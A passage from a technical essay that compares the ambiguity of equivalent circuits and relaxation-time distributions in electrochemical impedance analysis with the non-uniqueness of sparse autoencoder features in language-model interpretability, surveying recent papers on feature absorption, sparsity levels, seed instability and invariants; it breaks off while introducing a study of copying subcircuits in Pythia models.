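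The second-order formula gives an even clearer case. In terms of s, its denominator is 1 + (σ₁/σ₀)s − (σ₂/σ₀)s². The simulated σ₂ is positive, so the denominator is zero at some positive value of s. Every pole of a chain of resistor–capacitor pairs lies at a negative value, −1/τ. No DRT can therefore reproduce the formula exactly, and yet the program returned several well-separated peaks for it. (The formula is a low-frequency approximation, so the misplaced pole is no objection to using it at low frequencies.)

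### Other kinds of part

Diffusion causes the same problem in ordinary batteries. In their DRT review, Wang and colleagues consider a substance that diffuses into a layer and cannot leave at the back. They split the impedance into a capacitor and an infinite series of resistor–capacitor pairs, with time constants τ₀/π², τ₀/4π², τ₀/9π² and so on, so this one process has infinitely many peaks. Hahn and colleagues found a similar pattern in a commercial lithium-ion cell and attributed the largest peak and the three next to it to diffusion. The peak positions matched the theoretical formula only to within a factor of eight, which they put down to uneven diffusion in the porous electrodes, the overlap of the two electrodes and the regularization.

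An analyst who expects diffusion can build it into the integral. *Electrochemical Impedance Imaging via the Distribution of Diffusion Times* (2017) replaces the resistor–capacitor pair with the response of a diffusion process, so the distribution shows how long diffusion takes along paths of different lengths. Effendy and colleagues describe an application to a silicon-nanowire battery electrode, where the method gave a distribution of wire radii that electron microscopy then confirmed. This is much stronger support than a good fit, because the microscope measured the radii independently.

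When microscopy is unavailable, one might compare how well different circuit elements fit the data. *Learning relaxation time distributions from spectral induced polarization data* (2026) made this comparison for spectral induced polarization, a geophysical method related to impedance spectroscopy. Ordinary relaxations gave reconstruction errors 41 to 47% lower than diffusion-like Warburg elements. When the exponent that distinguishes the two was fitted rather than fixed, it reached the value for ordinary relaxation.

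However, the comparison favours ordinary relaxations from the start. Plank and colleagues derive a formula for a spread of ordinary relaxations that exactly reproduces the broader Warburg response, whereas no spread of Warburg responses can produce a narrow arc. The result therefore shows that the data contain features too narrow for Warburg elements, but not that the material consists of ordinary relaxations.

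Effendy and colleagues describe another criterion, a version of Occam's razor. If two kinds of part fit equally well, the analyst should prefer the one that needs the simpler distribution, so one diffusion element is better than an infinite series of pairs. The rule is reasonable, but it is another prior, and analysts can use it only to compare the kinds of part they have thought to try.

### Peaks as candidates

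The DRT is still useful. Huang (2025), in *A user's guide to the distribution of relaxation times (DRT)*, calls it an empirical representation of the data and recommends it as a first analysis to guide the choice of a model. He warns that it can produce false peaks, and that it reduces visual overlap but cannot improve the resolution of the measurement. In his workflow, the analyst checks the data, computes the DRT with a reproducible setting, and then uses knowledge of the cell to decide which peaks represent processes. Wang and colleagues also want evidence from other measurements, such as how a peak shifts with temperature, before anyone assigns the peak to a mechanism.

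Used this way, the DRT is a good source of hypotheses. It can suggest that a lopsided arc contains two processes when an analyst fitting circuits by eye might have tried only one, and it gives rough time constants for both.

Recent neural-network versions try to remove the hand-tuned λ. In *Physics-informed distribution of relaxation times estimation and latent-space condition monitoring* (Gorenc, Gradišar and colleagues, 2026), a small convolutional network takes a spectrum and outputs a DRT. Training reduces the difference between the measured impedance and the impedance computed by inserting that DRT into the integral. There is no explicit smoothness penalty, so the smoothing comes from the network's structure. One type of layer in an early version produced false ripples, so Gorenc and colleagues had to replace it. They chose the final size, about 12,000 parameters, after comparing 216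 designs.

They tested it on noisy synthetic spectra of two resistor–CPE pairs. When the time constants differed by a factor of ten, the Nyquist plot showed a single broad arc, but the network found both peaks, and the larger error in position was only about 16%. However, all 1,000 training spectra for this test also contained exactly two processes, so the test doesn't show whether the network would return one peak for a cell with one process.

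The main advantage is that one network processes all the spectra from an experiment, so differences between their DRTs can't come from a change in λ. On 603 spectra from a fuel-cell stack, ridge regression, an earlier neural network and the new one all found the dominant process between about 1 and 10 hertz. Ridge regression showed it as nearly constant over time, while both networks showed a second process gradually emerging. Gorenc and colleagues write that changes in their DRTs from another experiment reflect "genuine electrochemical change and nothing else". Using one network makes this more plausible but doesn't guarantee it, because any bias in the network affects all the spectra.

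"Physics-informed" here means that the proposed DRT must satisfy the integral. The integral still assumes a chain of resistor–capacitor pairs, and the simulated ionic liquid also satisfies it.

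## Sparse features and the assumptions that select them

A DRT program estimates only resistances, because the analyst has fixed the time constants in advance. Training a sparse autoencoder adjusts both the directions in its dictionary and the activity of each direction on each input, so there are more ways to reach the same reconstruction. This problem predates sparse autoencoders, which, as Barez and colleagues note, build directly on decades of work on sparse coding.

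### Where the assumptions enter

In more detail than before, an SAE computes its activities as z = g(Wh + c), where training sets W and c, and the function g makes most entries zero. The reconstruction is ĥ = Dz + b, where the columns of D are the features and b is a constant list, the bias. Written out, the standard objective is the average of

‖h − Dz − b‖² + λ‖z‖₁, with z ≥ 0 and every column of D of length 1.

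Without the condition on length, training could double every column and halve every activity, which would halve the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged.

Many newer SAEs limit the number of active features more directly. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest activities for each input and sets the rest to zero, while a BatchTopK SAE fixes only the average number of active features per input across a batch. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature, sets activities below it to zero, and penalizes the number of active features. Researchers call the average number of active features per input L0.

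The penalty on ‖z‖₁ acts as a prior, like the ridge penalty in a DRT. The prior probability of an activity z falls off as exp(−z/β), and λ = 2σ²/β for Gaussian errors with standard deviation σ. But λ reflects only one of several assumptions.

| Part of the SAE | Assumption |
|---|---|
| The sum Dz + b | Concepts are directions, and their contributions add up |
| λ, or the limit k | Few concepts are present at a time |
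| The number of columns in D | Concepts divide up at a certain level of detail |
| The encoder g(Wh + c) | A simple boundary separates the inputs that contain a concept from the rest |

Every SAE shares the assumption in the top row, so it is easy to overlook. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) contrasts it with methods that treat concepts as points. Those methods rebuild an activation as a weighted average of a few points, so the result always lies between them, whereas an SAE's reconstruction can extend any distance along each direction.

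### Animals and dogs

A small example shows how the sparsity assumption can select the wrong dictionary. Let a ("animal") and d ("dog") be orthogonal directions of length 1. Half of the inputs represent animals other than dogs and equal a, and the other half represent dogs and equal a + d. The bias is zero for now.

| Dictionary | Activities for other animals | Activities for dogs | Average number active | Average ‖z‖₁ |
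|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and d | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| a and (a + d)/√2 | 1 and 0 | 0 and √2 | 1 | 1.21 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly. The upper one matches how the data were made, but the lower one is sparser by either measure, so training favours it. The standard encoder can compute the lower activities exactly, as (a − d)·h and √2 d·h, so it doesn't prevent this. The texts that activate the lower dictionary's first feature would be about every kind of animal except dogs. Interpretability researchers call this kind of gap "feature absorption".

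A smaller λ would not correct the choice. If the reconstruction is exact, the activities add up to at least the length of h, by the triangle inequality. They equal that length only when every active feature points along h. With enough features available, the dictionary with the lowest loss therefore has one feature for each direction in which the data lie, however small λ is.

With a TopK SAE, by contrast, the result depends on k. With k = 1, the dictionary of a and d cannot reconstruct a dog, so the objective again selects the lower dictionary. With k = 2, both dictionaries have zero error, and so does every other pair of directions with both a and a + d between them. There are infinitely many such dictionaries, and they all have the same error, much as circuits A, B and C all have the same impedance.

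A bias would change the result, because b = a would account for the animal part of every input and leave only d to add for dogs. This works only because every input here contains a. In ordinary text, most inputs have nothing to do with animals, and a constant animal vector would cause errors on those inputs.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, proves a general version for the standard objective without assuming a particular encoder. Suppose a dictionary has two features, "dog" and "labrador", and the labrador activity is shifted to have an average of zero and rescaled so that its lowest value is −1. In an optimal dictionary, minus the cosine of the angle between the two features must lie within the range that this rescaled activity covers while "dog" is inactive. Since "labrador" is never active without "dog", its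 rescaled activity is always −1 when "dog" is inactive. The cosine must then be 1, which means the two features have the same direction. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain a separate feature that is active only when another one is.

Dorrell checked this condition on an SAE for GPT-2 small. Among 3,700 sufficiently active features, none of the 14 million pairs violated it on text like that used in training. Some pairs did violate it when Dorrell applied the same SAE to French or German Wikipedia or to computer code. Finding no "labrador" inside "dog" in an SAE is not evidence for or against the network representing that hierarchy, because the training objective would have removed it from the SAE anyway.

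### Dictionary size

The size of the dictionary limits how far this process can go. Researchers have long observed feature splitting, in which a broad feature of a small SAE becomes several narrower ones in a larger SAE. For example, a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, splits into features for its letters, digits and encoded characters. One might hope that splitting stops once the dictionary has room for every concept the network uses.

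*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this hope. It calls a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit divides into smaller ones. To test completeness, the researchers trained eight SAEs on GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and inserted features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Features whose cosine similarity with every feature in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 tended to improve its reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed some information. The SAE with 1,536 features had 657 without a close counterpart in the smallest SAE, including one for the phrase "make sure".

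Larger dictionaries are more complete, but their features may not be atomic. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three shapes that each come in three colours. A small SAE can use six features, three for colour and three for shape, with two active at a time. A larger one can use nine features, one for each combination, such as "blue square". The sparsity penalty favours the nine because only one is active at a time.

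To look for such compounds in a real dictionary, they trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions of the first. The second SAE had 2,304 features, with about four active at a time. It split the feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

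This is good evidence that many features have interpretable parts. It doesn't show that those parts are the real units, because the second SAE relies on the same sparsity assumption as the first, and Leask and colleagues chose its size. It also explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so much of "Einstein" may not be a sum of these parts. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and advise researchers to choose an SAE size that suits the task.

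Goodness of fit doesn't indicate how wide to make a dictionary. In their GPT-2 series, the reconstruction error fell each time the dictionary was widened, from 2.72 for the smallest to 1.14 for the largest, while L0 stayed between 35 and 44. According to Dorrell's analysis, a sufficiently wide dictionary can have a separate feature for every direction from the bias to a data point, which would make it close to a list of the data. The exceptions are points so close to the bias that encoding them isn't worth the penalty.

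### Too few active features

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that a common way of comparing SAE designs can reject the correct dictionary. Researchers usually treat L0 as a matter of preference, so they plot reconstruction error against L0 for several designs and prefer the one with the lowest error at each L0.

One experiment used artificial activations generated from 50 orthogonal directions in a 100-dimensional space. On average 11 directions were active at once, and some tended to occur together. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered all 50 directions. With an L0 of 18, some features were mixtures, but many were still correct. With an L0 of 5, every feature was affected.

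The SAE with an L0 of 5 had a reconstruction error of 2.73. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built another by hand from the true directions, with the same L0, and its error was 4.88. When an SAE can use only five features for an input that contains eleven, it reconstructs the input better if each feature also includes a little of the features that usually occur with it. They prove that below the true L0 the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum, so training moves away from it. In a smaller test with five directions, they started training at the correct dictionary with an L0 of 1.8 instead of the true 2, and the SAE still learned mixtures of the directions.

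Directions that rarely occur together cause a similar problem with the opposite sign. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a feature for French poetry that contains a negative component of the Harry Potter direction. Steering a model with this feature would also push it away from Harry Potter, which a user would have no reason to expect.

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect measure, the average absolute cosine between pairs of features. Mixing makes features more alike, and on the artificial data this average was lowest at an L0 of exactly 11. For SAEs with 32,768 features on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, the average rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. The features were also most useful for classifying texts at an L0 of around 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider too low.

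Their case against very low L0 is strong because two different measures agree. The figure of 200 is less certain. On one layer of Gemma, the curve was nearly flat over a wide range, and they recommend the measure mainly for ruling out clearly wrong values. At an L0 of 750, some features seemed to be active too often and others too rarely, so there may be no single correct L0.

The measure also assumes that the true directions are nearly orthogonal, as they are in the artificial data. It would select the right dictionary in the animal example, where a and d have a cosine of 0 and the rival pair has 0.71, but only because the example makes a and d orthogonal. The correct L0 alone would not be enough to identify the right dictionary there, because at the true average of 1.5 both dictionaries reconstruct the data perfectly and the objective does not favor either.

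### What the encoder can separate

Even with the right size and L0, an SAE can find only concepts that its encoder can detect. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes SAE training as sparse coding with the added constraint that the encoder must be able to produce the activities. Each type of encoder therefore builds in its own assumption about how the network arranges its concepts.

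With a ReLU or JumpReLU encoder, a feature is active on one side of a flat boundary. If a network used weak, medium and strong activity along one direction for three different concepts, no flat boundary would isolate the medium one. A TopK encoder keeps only the k most active features for each input, so the regions in which features are active look more like pyramids, and it can separate concepts that differ in angle. But k is the same for every input, which implicitly assumes that all concepts have the same number of dimensions.

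Hindupur and colleagues point to evidence that language models break both assumptions. Some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions, while the truth of a statement may need only one. Their encoder, SpaDE, can handle curved boundaries and varying numbers of dimensions. They report that it found concepts the other types of SAE missed, in experiments ranging from toy data to real activations, and conclude that different SAEs are not interchangeable. SpaDE also has a built-in assumption about how concepts are arranged, though a less restrictive one.

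### Same data, different features

In the examples so far, different choices by the researcher led to different dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, kept every choice the same. They trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and varied only the random initialization.

The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, like the numbering of the resistor–capacitor pairs in a chain, so features must be matched before two dictionaries can be compared. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each feature in one SAE with exactly one in the other to maximize total similarity. Each feature has one direction that the encoder uses to detect it and another that the decoder uses to rebuild the activations, so they ran the matching separately on the encoder and decoder directions. They counted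 a feature as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

Two TopK SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. SAEs with 32,768 features, trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M, shared 42%. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so even shared features can differ. However, matching features one at a time cannot show whether groups of unmatched features cover the same subspace.

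Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one SAE still had no counterpart in the other eight. The trend suggested that a modest number of runs would always leave some features unmatched.

Some of the unmatched features were interpretable. A language model described each feature from texts that activate it, then used the description to predict which other texts would. These predictions were more accurate on average for features that appeared in more of the SAEs, but they were also accurate for some unmatched features. One of these responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The model predicted this feature's activity from its description with 87% accuracy, but the feature's cosine similarity to its assigned partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. A feature can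 therefore have a clear and accurate description and still be absent from an equally careful analysis of the same network.

Paulo and Belrose also varied the settings:

- Larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their features.
- Raising k, so that more features were active at once, also reduced the overlap.
- Longer training increased it.
- On GPT-2, SAEs trained with the ‖z‖₁ penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity.

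Earlier studies of small SAEs with the ‖z‖₁ penalty had found that over 90% of features were shared, so the 30% figure doesn't apply to all SAEs. Another group, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), found the same difference between SAE types in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*. When they ran each method three times on the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, TopK gave the least consistent features and the ‖z‖₁ penalty usually gave the most consistent.

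Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the training objective's many local optima, which lead runs with different starting points to different dictionaries. The disagreement is partly unstable estimation, in the sense used earlier for subcircuits, because longer training reduces it. But longer training can also make two SAEs agree on the wrong dictionary. In the animal example, every successful run with the ‖z‖₁ penalty would return a and (a + d)/√2.

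### When the dictionary is recoverable

Sparse coding has only one answer under certain known conditions. In the simplest case, the dictionary is known and only the activities must be found. The dictionary's coherence μ is the largest absolute cosine between two of its directions. Donoho and Elad proved in 2003 that low coherence and enough sparsity together guarantee a unique answer, a result that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso discuss. If some combination of fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 directions produces an input, no other combination of fewer than that many directions produces it.

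This guarantee is too weak for typical SAEs. In a space of N dimensions, K directions must have a coherence of at least

√((K − N)/(N(K − 1))).

For 4,096 directions in the 768 dimensions of Pythia 160M, μ is at least 0.033, so even with the best possible dictionary, the theorem guarantees recovery for at most 15 active features. SAEs of that size often use 40. Recovery may still succeed beyond the limit, because the theorem covers the worst case. Other results allow the number of active features to grow with 1/μ² instead of 1/μ, but they show only that no nearby dictionary is better.

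Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, study SAEs without a sparsity penalty. They prove that the true features are the unique best solution when almost never more than one is active at a time and no two point in similar directions. Otherwise recovery can fail. In one of their examples, two concepts point in opposite directions with strengths 1.0 and 0.8, and the SAE outputs a single concept with strength 0.2. They count this as a failure of the SAE, but no method could recover the two strengths from that activation alone, because strengths of 0.2 and 0 produce the same activation. The activation determines only the difference between the strengths, just as measuring across two resistors in series determines only the sum of their resistances.

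When the dictionary is unknown too, the concepts must also occur in varied combinations. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, give conditions under which two separately trained SAEs must nearly agree on both the dictionary and the activities, apart from the order and sign of the features:

- Both SAEs reconstruct the activations with little error.
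- Features that occur in any two inputs, taken together, are close to orthogonal.
- For any two features, some pairs of inputs share only the first, and other pairs share nothing although each input contains one of the two.
- The activities vary over a range of values within each combination.

The dog example fails the third condition because any two inputs that share d also share a. Any strict hierarchy of concepts fails it for the same reason.

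Nelson and colleagues also prove that agreement on the dictionary isn't enough. A dictionary that contained a, d and (a + d)/√2 would allow two descriptions of every dog, and two encoders could choose different ones. The researchers therefore measure the overlap of the active features, which is the number active in both SAEs divided by the number active in either.

The paper tested three changes to the TopK design. AbsTopK lets activities be negative, so one feature can represent both a direction and its opposite. iSAE adds a penalty that keeps features that occur together close to orthogonal. iSAE-ME also replaces the one-step encoder with one that refines the activities over five steps. The synthetic data came from 4,096 random directions.

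| SAE | Synthetic data: mean cosine of matched features | Synthetic data: overlap of active features | Pythia 160M: mean cosine | Pythia 160M: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| AbsTopK | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| iSAE | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

On synthetic data, the full set of changes makes the SAE almost perfectly reproducible. Part of the improvement comes from the test, since the synthetic activities could be negative and an ordinary TopK SAE cannot represent that with one feature. On Pythia, the simplest change gives the most reproducible SAE. iSAE-ME is slightly less reproducible than the ordinary TopK SAE, although it has the lowest reconstruction error of the four.

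Nelson and colleagues think the remaining obstacle is optimization. Another possibility is that Pythia's activations are not sums of 40 directions out of 4,096. iSAE-ME's error was 0.148 on Pythia and 0.001 on the synthetic data, and the theorem guarantees close agreement only when the error is small. These results don't show which explanation is right. All four SAEs were about equally good at detecting given concepts in text, with accuracies between 90.6 and 90.9%, so the choice of dictionary hardly matters for that purpose.

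Chen, Sheen and colleagues changed the training method instead. Their algorithm adjusts each feature's threshold until the feature is active at a chosen frequency, and they prove that a simplified version recovers the true features if the data follow their statistical model. They treat reordering features, rescaling them and splitting them into parts as harmless. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the practical version was more reproducible than TopK, but in three of four comparisons it was less reproducible than the ordinary ‖z‖₁ penalty, which has no such proof.

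We therefore don't know whether the activations of language models meet the conditions for recovery, and there are reasons to doubt that they do. Circular arrangements such as the days of the week don't fit a model of independent directions, and when one concept implies another, as "dog" implies "animal", the two don't occur in varied enough combinations. The proofs show that an SAE can find the true features if the network has features of the assumed kind, but they don't show that it has them, which is what interpretability researchers would like to establish.

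### Sparsity and smoothing compared

The sparsity level of an SAE and λ in a DRT both limit the complexity of the solution. An L0 that is too low mixes features, much as too much smoothing merges peaks. An L0 that is too high produces false features, much as too little smoothing produces ripples. The analyst cannot simply choose the setting with the smallest error in either case.

The comparison fails when the data improve. With better measurements, an electrochemist can reduce λ, and the DRT approaches the one distribution that perfect data would determine. Activations have almost no measurement noise, and researchers can record billions of them. But in the animal example, where the data are already perfect, the penalty still selects the wrong dictionary at any λ above zero that leaves the features active, and at λ = 0 nothing selects a dictionary.

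The DRT is also more reproducible than SAE features. Ridge regression with a fixed grid and λ has exactly one solution, so two laboratories with the same spectrum will get the same DRT. Two SAEs trained on the same activations with the same settings may share less than a third of their features if their random seeds differ. An electrochemist can therefore document the choice of solution completely by reporting λ and the grid, but an interpretability researcher would have to report the seed as well as the settings.

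## What equally good explanations have in common

An analyst who cannot choose between circuits A, B and C can still report what they share. All the models that are indistinguishable on the available evidence form an equivalence class. An invariant is a quantity that is the same for every member of the class, or a statement that is true of every member. A claim about an invariant doesn't depend on which member is correct, provided that the correct one is in the class.

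### What circuits A, B and C share

Anything an analyst can calculate from the shared impedance, (2 + 3s)/((1 + s)(1 + 2s)), is an invariant. Examples are the total resistance of 2 Ω, the poles at −1 and −1/2, and the zero at −2/3. These four numbers determine the impedance, so every other invariant follows from them. The individual resistances differ between the circuits, so they are not invariants.

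The poles and the zero have a physical meaning that doesn't depend on a circuit diagram. If the experimenter interrupts the current, the voltage decays as a sum of two exponentials with time constants of 1 and 2 seconds, which come from the poles. If they step the voltage and hold it, the current surges and then settles with a time constant of 1.5 seconds, which comes from the zero.

Two more invariants describe the cell at high frequencies, where 1/Z approaches (2/3)s + 5/9, the admittance of a 0.667 F capacitor in parallel with a 1.8 Ω resistor.

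| Invariant | In A | In B | In C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total resistance, 2 Ω | 1 Ω + 1 Ω | 1.8 Ω + 0.2 Ω | The 2 Ω resistor |
| High-frequency capacitance, 0.667 F | 1 F and 2 F in series | The outer capacitor | The outer capacitor |
| High-frequency resistance, 1.8 Ω | A formula with all four elements | The 1.8 Ω resistor | 2 Ω and 18 Ω in parallel |
| Time constants from the poles, 1 s and 2 s | R times C for each pair | Solutions of a quadratic | Solutions of a quadratic |

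Only B has a 1.8 Ω resistor, but anyone who has fitted A or C can calculate the same value.

### Equivalent circuits as measurement models

Harrington and van den Driessche recommend using an equivalent circuit first as a measurement model. They compare this to deciding whether data follow a straight line or a parabola, where the answer is the same whether the line is written as y = mx + c or as (y − y₀)/(x − x₀) = m. Similarly, a successful fit of any one of circuits A, B and C shows that the impedance has two poles and one zero.

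This already restricts the reaction mechanism. Harrington and van den Driessche give a counting rule for reactions with adsorbed species (substances bound to the electrode surface). It applies when dissolved substances move too fast to affect the rate. Let r be the number of independent reaction steps when electrons count as a substance, and r′ the number without them. The smallest circuit that fits has r resistors, not counting the solution's, and a total of r′ + 1 capacitors and inductors. It passes direct current only if r is larger than r′.

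Their example is a surface site where a molecule binds, rearranges and leaves. The three steps together return the site to its starting state, so only two are independent if electrons are ignored (r′ = 2). If binding releases an electron and the other steps involve none, counting electrons makes all three steps independent (r = 3). The circuit then has three resistors, three capacitors and a path for direct current. If the molecule instead takes an electron back on leaving, the electrons cancel and r is only 2. That circuit has two resistors and three capacitors. It blocks direct current even though the reaction keeps running, so a blocked circuit does not show that the reaction has stopped.

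Circuits A, B and C each have two resistors, two capacitors and a path for direct current, so r = 2 and r′ = 1. Some reactions with one adsorbed species, such as the oxidation of hydrogen on platinum, can have these numbers. The rule narrows the candidate mechanisms but doesn't select one. It also assumes a single reacting surface, and two simple electrodes in series would give the same impedance without any adsorbed species.

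Whether the circuit needs an inductor is another invariant that gives information about the reaction. In circuits of resistors and capacitors, the poles and zeros alternate along the negative axis, as −1, −2/3 and −1/2 do here. Some reactions break this pattern, and their equivalent circuits need an inductor even though there is no magnetic field at the electrode. With one adsorbed species, an inductor is needed only if one step releases electrons while forming that species and another releases electrons while removing it.

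The values of individual elements are less informative, because most of them mix several processes. Even the simple three-element circuit has an equivalent layout in which one resistor equals Rs + Rct. Mixing is unavoidable when diffusion is involved, because the Warburg coefficient in the Randles circuit depends on both the reaction and diffusion. In a chain of pairs such as A, the double-layer capacitance affects both capacitors rather than appearing as a single element. It satisfies 1/Cdl = 1/C₁ + 1/C₂, which gives the 0.667 F in the table.

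Harrington and van den Driessche still prefer some forms for particular purposes. Studies of oscillating reactions need the poles and zeros, which show whether the system is stable. A chain of pairs gives good starting values for a fit, because each pair corresponds to a visible semicircle. For finding rate constants, they usually recommend the ladder layout of B, because its elements convert easily into the coefficients of the fraction, which are sums of products of rate constants. With only one adsorbed species, a form with an inductor is simpler. It is better to fit the most useful form directly than to convert another form into it afterwards, because the conversion magnifies measurement errors. These preferences are based on convenience and accuracy, and don't imply that the preferred circuit describes the electrode more truly than its equivalents.

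Harrington (2013) goes further in a conference abstract, *How to Choose an Equivalent Circuit*, arguing that different equivalent circuits yield the same key kinetic information as a purely kinetic model. The charge-transfer resistance is a good test of this. Harrington and van den Driessche define it by the response of the reaction current to a change in potential too fast for the surface composition to follow. To find it from a circuit, the analyst replaces every capacitor except the double-layer capacitor with a wire. This gives 1.8 Ω for circuit B. For circuit C, it gives 2 Ω and 18 Ω in parallel, which is also 1.8 Ω. Circuit A needs the longer formula but gives the same result. By this definition, reading a charge-transfer resistance of 1 Ω directly from circuit A is a mistake.

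So Harrington is right, provided the cell is a single electrode of the assumed kind. If the cell consists of two interfaces with 1 Ω each, 1.8 Ω is still an exact property of its impedance, but it isn't the charge-transfer resistance of either interface. The total resistance needs less interpretation. Harrington and van den Driessche prove that in any stable system it equals the change in potential divided by the change in steady current, which an experimenter can measure without an impedance spectrum.

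### A correct resistance and the wrong reaction step

An analyst can also draw the wrong conclusion from an invariant by applying the wrong rule to it. Harrington and van den Driessche show this with the oxidation of hydrogen on platinum. In the first step, a hydrogen molecule leaves one atom on the surface and releases a proton and an electron. In the second, the adsorbed atom comes off as another proton and electron. Suppose the second step is much slower and so determines the overall rate.

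Electrochemists look for the slow step with the transfer coefficient α, which measures how steeply the current rises with the potential E:

current ∝ exp(αFE/RT).

The value of α comes from the slope of a plot of potential against the logarithm of the steady current. A value near 0.5 suggests that the first electron transfer is the slow step. Here α is about 1.5 because a higher potential puts more hydrogen on the surface, which contributes 1, and speeds up the slow step, which contributes about 0.5.

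Analysts often make the same plot with 1/Rct in place of the current and interpret the slope in the same way. But Rct describes changes too fast for the amount of adsorbed hydrogen to follow, so only the direct effect on electron transfer remains and α comes out at 0.5. The usual rule will then lead them to conclude that the first step is slow. Harrington and van den Driessche calculated both plots for one set of rate constants, and the slopes differed by the expected factor of three.

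The equivalent circuits all give the same Rct, so choosing another one would not have prevented this error. The resistance is correct, but the rule for interpreting α applies only to steady currents.

### An exact invariant in attention heads

Some invariants of neural networks are just as exact. An attention head multiplies the activations of each word by one matrix, W_Q, to get a query, and by another, W_K, to get a key. The score that determines how much word i attends to word j is

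(W_Q hᵢ)ᵀ(W_K hⱼ) = hᵢᵀ(W_QᵀW_K)hⱼ.

Doubling every query and halving every key changes both W_Q and W_K but leaves all the scores the same. More generally, W_K can be multiplied by any invertible matrix if W_Q is adjusted to compensate. The separate matrices are therefore like two resistors in series, and the product W_QᵀW_K is like their sum. According to *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025), this product and a similar one for the values and outputs uniquely determine how a head behaves. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) uses such quantities to characterize heads without running the model.

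These products describe part of the mechanism, since they determine which words a head will attend to for given activations. But they are invariant only under changes of basis inside a head, and two networks with the same outputs can have quite different heads. Researchers who disagree about the features or subcircuits of one network already have the same weights and therefore the same products.

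### Features that reappear

For sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the candidate explanations are only approximate. Paulo and Belrose had found that changing the random seed alters many of the features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) looked for what stays the same. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on the same activations from one layer of GPT-2. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a close match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 52% of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the runs. About 10% were unstable and reappeared in at most 5%.

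Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the language model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The automatic descriptions of the two groups also differed. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% for unstable features and 32% for stable ones.

Reporting a list of stable features is therefore sensible, but the list depends on the method. In SAEs with the ‖z‖₁ penalty, 81% of features were stable and less than 1% were unstable, but these SAEs explained only 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for the TopK SAEs. Stability also doesn't show that a feature is correct, because every run can produce the same wrong feature, as in the animal example.

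Stability is more useful for rejecting features than for confirming them. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features collapsed, yet automatic descriptions of the features could still score well. The conference abstract of *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* recommends stability as a "faithfulness filter" and a "null check". The experiment with random weights supports its use as a null check, but a wrong feature that appears in every run would pass the faithfulness filter.

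Gerasimov and colleagues also propose an invariant for the unstable features, the subspace they occupy together. It is similar in every run, even though the individual features rarely reappear. To show how this can happen, they generated artificial activations from 100 directions in a 32-dimensional space, with 20 of the directions in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed. Features from the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run, because the SAE represented the plane with different directions in each run.

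In this example the plane is a correct but incomplete answer, because the data came from 20 specific directions within it. A further analysis partly recovered those directions by grouping the inputs on which only one unstable feature was active. The data therefore contained information that the SAEs had missed, whereas even perfect impedance data contain nothing that could distinguish A, B and C.

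In GPT-2 itself, the subspace is too large to reveal much about mechanism. The effective rank of the unstable features, a measure of how many dimensions they spread over, was 59 to 65% of the layer's 768 dimensions (at least 450), compared with about 80% for stable features. Part of this difference may be because there were about five times as many stable features to fill the space. Gerasimov and colleagues also say they have not shown that every unstable feature arises as in their artificial example.

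### Subcircuits that work on each other's inputs

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou and colleagues asked whether language models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms. Each prompt contained five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, so the model should repeat the target next. They drew each prompt's words from one of four frequency bands, or from a mixture as a control. They searched for a subcircuit three times in each of these five conditions for each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 subcircuits.

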